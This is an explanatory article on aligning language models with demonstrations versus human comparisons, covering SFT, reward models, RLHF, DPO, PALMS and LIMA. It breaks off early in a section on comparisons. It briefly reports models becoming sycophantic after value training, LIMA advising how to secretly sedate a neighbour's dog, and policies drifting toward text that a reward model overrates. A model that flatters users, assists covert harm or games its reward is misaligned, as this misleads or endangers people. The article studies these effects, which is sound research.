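# Small curated demonstration sets versus human comparisons for aligning AI models, and the biases each brings

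## How a model learns from examples and from comparisons

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, developers adjust it on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions.

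Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while a model with further training replies that the capital is Paris.

The further training that aligns a model relies on evidence of what people want, which comes in two main kinds. A demonstration is an example of the desired output for a given prompt, which someone has made or selected for the model to imitate. A comparison, or preference pair, consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Annotators are the people whom developers pay or recruit to supply either kind.

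In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets about a fish with an ocean in her heart. The other used a looser metre and played on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory. An annotator who reads both and picks one has made a comparison. To give a demonstration for the same prompt, the annotator would have to write a goldfish poem or find one worth copying. The comparison takes only a click, but it gives less information. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be good, only better than the other.

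Image generators learn from the same two kinds of data. Their demonstrations are pictures that someone has matched with captions. Their comparisons often come from customers. Midjourney and most other popular generators show several pictures for each prompt, and according to Lambert, their makers train on the customer's choice.

### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a pretrained model to raise the probability of the demonstrations. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an output and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to that output. The aim is to find the parameters under which the whole set of demonstrations would have been most probable. If the demonstrations are independent, the probability of the set is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the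 product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, and the second form holds because the model writes an answer one token at a time. Before averaging, a demonstration adds 0.69 to the loss if the model already gives it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability is 1%. Apart from the data, the main change from the pretraining loss is that developers leave the prompt tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

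What does a model look like when this loss is as low as it can go? Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of demonstrators who answer prompt $x$ with $y$. For that prompt the average loss is the cross-entropy between $q$ and the model, and cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(q, \pi_\theta) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first part, the entropy of $q$, measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are, and training the model does not change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. So the loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta = q$, which means that a perfect imitator reproduces the demonstrators' mix of answers in the same proportions.

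This is often not what a developer wants. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it as true in half of its answers. The example is about pretraining text, but the same arithmetic applies to any data that a model imitates. In SFT, the remedy is to change $q$ by choosing better demonstrators or removing the weaker demonstrations.

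Real training only approximates this optimum. Many datasets contain only one answer per prompt, so the model must learn the mixture from answers to similar prompts.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison gives the model no text that it should simply copy, so developers usually begin by turning comparisons into numbers. The standard way is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every output has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

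$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding a hundred points to every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction. The scores therefore show only how answers to the same prompt compare, not how good they are in absolute terms.

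A reward model is a model fitted to comparisons that gives an output a single score. Developers typically start from the model that SFT produced and add a layer that outputs one number. Then they fit its parameters $\phi$ by the same maximum-likelihood reasoning as before, except that the thing to make probable is now the annotators' choices. With $y_w$ for the winner of each pair and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss is

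$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of comparisons. A reward model that puts the winner one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair. If it puts the loser one point ahead, the loss is 1.31.

The assumption behind all this is strong. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list two ways it fails. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each pair, and no set of single scores can represent such a circle. Annotators also differ from one another. If 73% of judgements favour A over B, every annotator may lean mildly towards A, or 73% of them may always choose A and the rest always choose B. The fitted gap is one point in both cases. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise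 choices alone cannot recover these groups and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

### From a score to behaviour

Preference optimisation means training a model to produce outputs of the kind preferred in comparisons. Its original form for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a reward model to comparisons. The language model then writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model therefore learns from its own answers, both good and bad, whereas SFT uses only good answers.

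If the score were the only goal, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score highly, because a reward model is accurate only for outputs like those on which developers fitted it. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

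Here $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL term penalizes the model for differing from this reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty also preserves some variety, since without it the model could collapse onto single high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution, at least on paper. Divide the objective by $\beta$ and change its sign, and the task becomes to minimise the average, over the model's own answers, of

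$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by whatever total $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the average equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Training can reduce only the divergence, because $Z(x)$ does not depend on the model being trained. The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best model under the objective is the reference model with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

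### Three answers

Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers, and demonstrators give A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. SFT at its optimum reproduces those shares, and the result becomes the reference model. Comparisons then yield rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With $\beta = 1$, each share gets multiplied by the exponential of its reward:

- A: 0.5 × e² = 0.5 × 7.389 = 3.695
- B: 0.4 × e¹ = 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087
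- C: 0.1 × e⁰ = 0.1 × 1 = 0.100

Dividing by the total, 4.882, gives 75.7% for A, 22.3% for B and 2.0% for C. So preference optimisation has raised A by about half, cut B nearly in half and left C rare.

A smaller $\beta$ makes straying cheaper and magnifies every difference in reward. At $\beta = 0.5$ the exponents double to 4, 2 and 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, and the model after SFT | 50% | 40% | 10% |
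| After preference optimisation, β = 10 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| β = 1 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| β = 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 0.3% |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | almost 0% |

With no penalty, the model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, an outcome that Raheja and Pochhi discuss as preference collapse. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, Bradley–Terry implies that 27% of judgements favour B, yet a model with a very small $\beta$ would almost never give B.

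The reference model matters just as much in this formula. If the rewards and $\beta = 1$ stay the same but the demonstrators give A 10% of the time, B 40% and C 50%, the trained model gives A 32% of the time, B 47% and C 21%. The most common answer is now B, which ranks second in the comparisons. Halving $\beta$ makes A the most common again, at 61%.

Something similar happens to an excellent answer that demonstrators rarely give. If the original example had a fourth answer, D, with a reward of 3 and a reference share of 0.1% taken from C, D's share would rise to only 0.4% at $\beta = 1$ but to 98% at $\beta = 0.1$. If D's reference probability were exactly zero, it would stay at zero for any reward and any $\beta$, because they only scale the reference probability.

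### Doing without the reward model

RLHF is laborious. It involves several models at once, and the language model has to generate fresh text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to aim at the same optimum directly from the comparisons, which they named direct preference optimisation (DPO). They begin by solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the factor by which the ideal model changes an answer's reference probability, that is, $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Then

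$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \rho^*(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute for real text. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is an expression for the annotators' choices in terms of the ideal model and the reference model alone. Putting the model in training in place of the ideal one, and fitting by maximum likelihood once more, gives the DPO loss:

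$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta$ is the same factor for the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the average runs over the comparisons in $\mathcal{D}$.

In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, A's probability rose from 50% to 75.7%, a factor of 1.51, while B's fell from 40% to 22.3%, a factor of 0.56. The logarithms of these factors are 0.41 and −0.59, and their difference of 1 equals A's lead over B in reward. The reward can therefore be recovered from the change in the model's probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt.

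DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and makes larger updates on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. They tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters, small by later standards, and found it at least as effective as RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

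The two methods share an optimum but behave differently in practice. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, and the model never generates its own answers during training. Raheja and Pochhi attribute DPO's greater tendency to overfit to its penalty, which holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model on the way there. Lambert notes that because the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, training can lower the probability of both, as long as the loser's falls further. The lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. He reads the published tests as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but developers still use it widely because it is much simpler.

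### The usual order, and who supplies the data

Developers normally run SFT first and preference optimisation second, a pattern that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. SFT comes first because annotators need reasonable answers to compare, which a model that only continues text seldom provides, and because the penalty keeps the model near a reference model, which should therefore already answer well. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train a reference model on the preferred answer from each comparison, using those answers as demonstrations.

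Recent training recipes are larger and have more stages. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, was trained on about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. This kind of reinforcement learning is common for mathematics and code, and uses neither demonstrations nor comparisons. Developers still use those to teach what a program can't check, such as tone, tact or whether a poem is good.

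In 2025 and 2026, many demonstrations and judgements come from models rather than people. Lambert reports that model-written demonstrations have largely replaced human ones, because strong models now write better answers at scale than most human annotators can, with exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. He finds the evidence on comparisons more mixed. Academic studies report that models' judgements work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Price explains part of the shift. He estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Laboratories disclose little about these practices, so his account is an informed practitioner's view that is hard to check from outside.

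Some comparisons now involve no judge. In those used to train Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, each winning answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and each losing answer from a related model with 0.6 billion. The theory is that the model being trained learns from the difference between the two answers. The preference in each pair is only a guess about which model writes better.

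### Where the positions part

This mathematics doesn't settle which kind of data a developer should collect. At best, SFT copies its data, so a developer who can choose excellent demonstrations might need little else, and perhaps not very many of them. The case for comparisons relies heavily on the claim that people find judging easier than demonstrating. Rafailov and colleagues remark that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Lambert says much the same more forcefully. Neither tests the claim, though the choice of data depends a good deal on whether it is true and for which tasks.

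It is also unclear how different demonstrations and comparisons are as evidence. A demonstrator who wrote A when B was equally easy to write has in some sense preferred A to B, so one could try to infer a reward from demonstrations alone. If that works, choosing between the two kinds of evidence is partly a choice of how to interpret the same data. But writing and judging are different tasks, and each can introduce its own biases. Writers bring their own habits and blind spots, while judges may favour responses that only look good at a glance. These biases need not cancel when a model is trained on one kind of evidence and then the other.

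In the example with three answers, changing either the demonstrations or $\beta$ was enough to change the most common answer. Real models have far more than three possible answers, and training never quite reaches the optimum, so the formula cannot show which stage has more influence on how the finished model behaves.

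## The case for a small set of well-chosen examples

A pretrained model can continue a text in the style of an encyclopaedia, a textbook or a forum joke, and a question alone does not determine which style it should use. If alignment mostly means making that choice, a few consistent demonstrations might be enough, because they only have to select a behaviour the model already has.

A toy calculation shows how quickly selection could work. Suppose a careful, factual manner starts with a 1% probability, and each demonstration is ten times as probable in that manner as in the others. Under Bayes' rule, the manner's probability would rise to 9% after one demonstration, 50% after two and 91% after three. SFT does not apply Bayes' rule, and real demonstrations teach several things at once, but this is roughly the intuition behind small datasets. As in preference optimisation, a manner that starts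 at zero probability stays at zero. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues for a strong version of the premise, that no amount of post-training (all the training after pretraining) can bring out a capability that pretraining never supplied.

A small set is also easier to keep consistent. SFT trains a model to imitate its data, so if a hundred writers with different opinions write the examples, the model's answers will be inconsistent too. One person can write a small set by following a single set of instructions, which avoids this problem.

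The other half of the case is political, because people can read a small dataset from beginning to end, object to a sentence and have it rewritten. Large datasets do not allow this. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and Agrawal (2024) had to devise a taxonomy of values and a framework for classifying the data to learn which human values three training datasets contained, one of them a set of comparisons from Anthropic. They found that knowledge and information-seeking dominated all three, while well-being, justice and rights were among the least represented, and it is quite possible that nobody chose this balance.

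### PALMS: eighty questions and answers

The first well-known attempt to align a large model this way was *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), published when OpenAI's largest language model was GPT-3. Solaiman and Dennison grouped sensitive topics into eight categories and wrote down a position for each, with their reasons. On health, the model should not diagnose or prescribe. On politics, it should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake. On human characteristics, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and likeability and treat both qualities as subjective, because promoting a single standard could reinforce "unhealthy, unattainable, or imperialist ideals".

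Next they wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy (for example, why San Francisco doesn't build more housing). The other ten targeted categories where the model had done badly at first. A professional writer composed the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words, in an encyclopaedic style with no first person, anecdotes or contractions. For the ten targeted questions, Solaiman and Dennison supplied an outline based on the written position. They checked the answers to the broad questions and changed whatever conflicted with their positions.

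One of the ten questions was "What makes a person beautiful?" The writer had an outline stating that beauty is subjective and that people will prefer some qualities, physical or personal, to others. The finished answer begins, "The attractiveness of a person is a highly subjective measure." It adds that standards vary between people, cultures and generations, and that some people look at facial features, some at personality and some at body shape and size. A critic might object that two of those three examples are physical. A set of 80 answers is small enough for someone to raise that objection and someone else to fix the answer.

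The whole set is at most 27,200 words, which takes about two hours to read. But OpenAI's data policy kept the 70 broad questions and their answers private, so outsiders could argue only about the positions and a sample of the targeted answers.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 on this set in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Good prose alone might improve a model, so they also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, of similar length, that they had not selected for any stance. Then they put 40 new questions, five per category, to all the models. Three human raters judged each answer without knowing which model had produced it, and scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. For the largest model, the average ratings were:

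| Category | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
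| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

Larger models improved more. An automatic toxicity score also fell. The control models scored between the untrained and trained ones, so good writing helped, but the chosen positions helped more. Most scores on 18 tests of ability, such as arithmetic and trivia, changed by less than one percentage point. The largest drop was in six-digit addition, from 78.6% to 76.6%.

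The biggest gain came in the category that includes beauty. This category may have had an advantage because at least two of the ten targeted questions belonged to it and the test included questions much like them. But Solaiman and Dennison count 34 of the 40 test questions as having no similar question in the training set, so the model must have generalised to some extent.

When asked "Who is the most beautiful person?", the original model described an old man without a wife, surrounded by children and grandchildren and still "healthy, wealthy and wise". The trained model replied that it depends on whom you ask, then described what some people believe, what other people believe and what "still others" may believe. The writer's answer on beauty follows the same sequence, so the model seems to have learned the writer's phrasing as well as the position.

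The researchers chose 80 examples because, in preliminary runs, punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60. These are largely matters of form, so the result does not show that 60 examples are enough to teach a value. An earlier version of the dataset failed. One of the two researchers had written the examples herself, and the model's answers were as substandard as the examples, and apparently more biased too. With so few examples, little else in the data can offset a writer's weaknesses.

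### New biases and a single country's values

The ratings measure agreement with the written positions, so they cannot detect a bias that the positions don't mention. Solaiman and Dennison therefore also had each model complete phrases such as "She was very" 800 times and recorded the most common descriptive word.

After training, some ugly associations disappeared, but new ones appeared. In the largest model, the top word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", and the top word for Black people became "Political". One smaller trained model associated women with "Tomboy", and another associated Jewish people with "Intelligence". Two of the small models still linked Muslims to terrorism. A single top word per model is a crude and noisy measure, so each of these results is weak evidence on its own. Together they suggest that training on 80 careful answers can change a model's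 associations in ways that nobody intended or would have noticed by reading the answers.

Later work found side effects on a larger scale, using comparisons instead of demonstrations. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, applied DPO to eight open models, each time on comparisons that rewarded one of 15 values, such as honesty or empathy. Training in one value brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Every value made the models' language more humanlike, and the models became more validating and sycophantic. So reading the data does not reveal all its effects, whether the data is a small set of demonstrations or a set of comparisons.

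Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that the positions they taught reflect a US point of view, influenced by US law and industry priorities, both of which powerful institutions largely shape. Three-quarters of the raters were white. Other groups could in principle write their own 80 answers, and the low cost makes that more realistic than training a model from scratch. But Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model generalises by drawing on similar text from pretraining, in which case the method may work poorly for cultures that the pretraining text barely covers. It follows from the selection argument that the people whom the original model serves worst may also find it hardest to correct with a few examples.

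In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged existing moral datasets into one large enough to mix with ordinary training data, but they say that aligning a model to a particular set of values is still an open problem.

### LIMA: a thousand answers

PALMS adjusted a model's behaviour on sensitive topics. Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to produce a general assistant from a small set of examples. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), they trained a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on exactly 1,000 demonstrations and no comparisons. They called the underlying idea the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should suffice.

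Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 examples, half of them scientific or technical. Another 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 were pieces of creative writing from Reddit. The researchers wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wanted varied questions but uniform answers. From Stack Exchange, for example, they took only well-rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and filtered out any written in the first person. In their own answers, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, which improved the model in early trials.

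The set has few examples, but it contains about 750,000 tokens, or more than half a million English words by the usual rule of thumb. A determined person could read it all, but arguing over it line by line would take weeks.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models, and could declare a tie. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The well-known 43% figure includes ties, and the workers preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57% of cases. The comparison used the other models' April 2023 versions, which their makers have long since replaced.

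Of the five models compared with LIMA, Alpaca 65B provides the cleanest test because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same pretrained model, using 52,000 demonstrations. LIMA beat it with about a fiftieth of the examples. DaVinci003 differed from LIMA in both its pretrained model and its later training, so LIMA's lead over it doesn't show that demonstrations work better than human comparisons. Showing that would require experiments that give both methods the same model and budget.

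Zhou and colleagues then used a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, to investigate why the small set worked. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6.

- **Quality:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers produced a model that scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers.
- **Diversity:** Stack Exchange, with its varied questions, gave better results than wikiHow, where every question is of the "how to" kind. The researchers concede that the two sites differ in other ways too.
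- **Quantity:** Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold brought no improvement.

The quality filter selected partly for style, and the grader, ChatGPT, may have given higher scores to answers in a chatbot's style. The plateau therefore shows that adding more examples stopped raising ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness, but it doesn't show whether the model had stopped improving in other ways.

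LIMA's original training set had no conversations of more than one turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the team added 30 example dialogues, it failed on only 1 of 46, which is strong evidence for careful selection. The safety results were weaker. The training set contained 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. For example, it recommended a sedative to a user who wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog.

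Zhou and colleagues say that constructing the examples takes significant mental effort and is difficult to scale up, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. Meta soon applied the approach to Emu, an image generator. Language model developers still sought high-quality examples but used many more of them, with about a million demonstrations for Tülu 3.

### What a hundred examples teach

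LIMA's main evidence was that people liked its answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy kept rising, and roughly followed a power law:

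$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.58. Under such a law, each additional example helps less, but accuracy keeps rising past a thousand examples.

To see what the models learned from the extra examples, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling up to the full training set. This fits well with the preliminary runs for PALMS, in which the qualities that settled at around 60 examples were mostly matters of form.

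They also compared LIMA's dataset with task-specific data. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task. GPT-4o then chose between the two models' answers, using the instructions that Zhou and colleagues had written for their own judges.

| | LIMA's 1,000 examples | 1,000 examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics: correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
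| School mathematics: judge's choice | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions: correct | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions: judge's choice | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly chose the model that was usually wrong, apparently because it wrote like a chatbot. This weakens LIMA's evidence, at least where an answer can look good without being right. But the same table also provides some support for small sets. A thousand examples of the right kind produced three times the accuracy that LIMA's examples did, so perhaps examples must be well chosen *for the task*.

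Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification", though they tested a stricter version than the original, in which pretraining supplies *all* of a model's knowledge and a few examples bring performance to its ceiling. To test the first claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on 100 news events from after its pretraining. It could then answer 65% of direct questions about them, or 81% if it had first been trained in multi-step reasoning. This shows that fine-tuning can add facts, though the models also invented details.

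Rising accuracy in mathematics is harder to interpret. The extra examples might create an ability to reason, or they might make an existing ability more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities, and the word "ability" in the original hypothesis is too vague to distinguish them.

### How deep the change goes

Asking which part of the model has to change can make the idea more precise. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final layer turns the result into a probability for each possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, call knowledge superficial if adjusting this final layer alone can capture it. They froze the rest of Llama 2 and trained the final layer to imitate Llama 2-Chat, Meta's fully aligned version.

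The adjusted models fully matched the aligned ones on tests of safety and toxicity. On average, they recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in school mathematics. In one example, the adjusted model had learned the format of a worked solution, but its arithmetic had not improved to match. It laid out a shopping problem in neat steps, then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

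This favours the small-set position where values are concerned, since refusing harmful requests seems to need only a shallow change. But a thousand examples won't necessarily teach that change. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LIMA's data, the share of harmful responses on a safety test rose from 66% to 84%. Prompting the model with a few restyled examples instead of training it brought the share down to 7%. The content of the examples evidently mattered more than their number. Shallow changes may also be easy to undo. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten samples can compromise a model's safety.

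Other evidence partly conflicts with the idea that the change is confined to the last layer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether open models could tell German texts written by people from those written by AI. Simple classifiers could detect the difference from the models' internal states both before and after post-training, but the models' own answers made poor use of this information, and post-training made the answers worse on average. This agrees with the hypothesis, because what the models represented about the text stayed largely intact. But in the two models with released intermediate versions, the change arose during SFT and was mainly in the early layers.

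Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages, where it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than the AI's own. A careful reader would have approved all 2,000 examples, but they covered only one kind of text, and the model applied what it learned from them to another.

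### Measuring how little it takes

The most ambitious attempt to rescue the hypothesis replaces its vague terms with a measurement. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how short a computer program can be if it is to reach a given score on a task. Let $T$ be the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the parameters of a pretrained model, which the program $P$ may use for free. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

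$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Without a pretrained model, a program that solves school mathematics problems written in ordinary English would presumably have to be enormous. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough for many such tasks if it can use a pretrained model.

The program can contain a prompt, some demonstrations on which to train the model, or a small set of additional parameters. Prompts and demonstrations count at their compressed size, with the model itself as the compressor. A text to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the SFT loss in different units. Demonstrations to which the model already gives high probability therefore take up few bits, which fits the idea of selecting something that is already there.

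No one can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and reported the best they found. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long raised it only to 78.4%, and even longer programs barely improved the score.

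Under this definition, the power law of Raghavendra and colleagues no longer refutes the hypothesis, because a little information can be enough for a good score even if a slightly better one requires far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject the focus on the final layer, since training only that layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

But the new definition is much harder to prove wrong than the original, because it sets no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score and requires only that many such tasks exist. We also can't yet determine how long a program a task would need without a model, so we can't measure how much pretraining contributes.

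By the same measure, post-training does more than the word "superficial" suggests. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K. After its developers' full post-training, it scored higher, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training greatly shortened the program needed for good performance, which pretraining had already made possible. Part of this effect may come from the post-training data, which included the benchmark's own training problems.

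The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. A prompt of a few hundred bytes may be the best of many that the researchers tried. The 80 answers in PALMS required written positions, outlines and a professional writer, and came after one failed attempt. LIMA's thousand examples took a great deal of filtering and writing. A model may need only a little information, but people still have to work out which information that is.

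## The case for learning from comparisons

Comparing two answers only requires recognising the better one, whereas writing a demonstration requires being able to produce a good answer. A reader who couldn't write a decent sonnet may still be able to pick the better of two, so comparisons might teach a model to do things that none of its annotators can do. Comparisons also seem to have two other advantages. Each one includes a worse answer, from which the model can learn what to avoid, and both answers can come from the model itself, so people correct the mistakes it actually makes.

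### The demonstrators' ceiling

At its optimum, SFT reproduces the demonstrators' mix of answers, so the model's answers are on average exactly as good as theirs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the SFT loss on two other grounds. The loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the careless ones.

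Imitation can still beat the average demonstrator by filtering out mistakes that are peculiar to individuals. Suppose that 60% of demonstrators solve a problem correctly and the other 40% make assorted mistakes, with no more than 5% of demonstrators making the same one. A perfect imitator that samples its answers at random will be right 60% of the time, but one that always gives its most probable answer will be right every time. Imitation can't filter out a mistake that most demonstrators make, and the loss doesn't favour answers better than any that people wrote.

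A judge can reward such an answer, provided that the model produces it at least occasionally.

### A backflip that nobody demonstrated

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. One of their tests used Hopper, a simulated robot made of a single jointed leg. A person has no natural way to steer its joints through a backflip, and it isn't obvious how to write a formula that rewards one.

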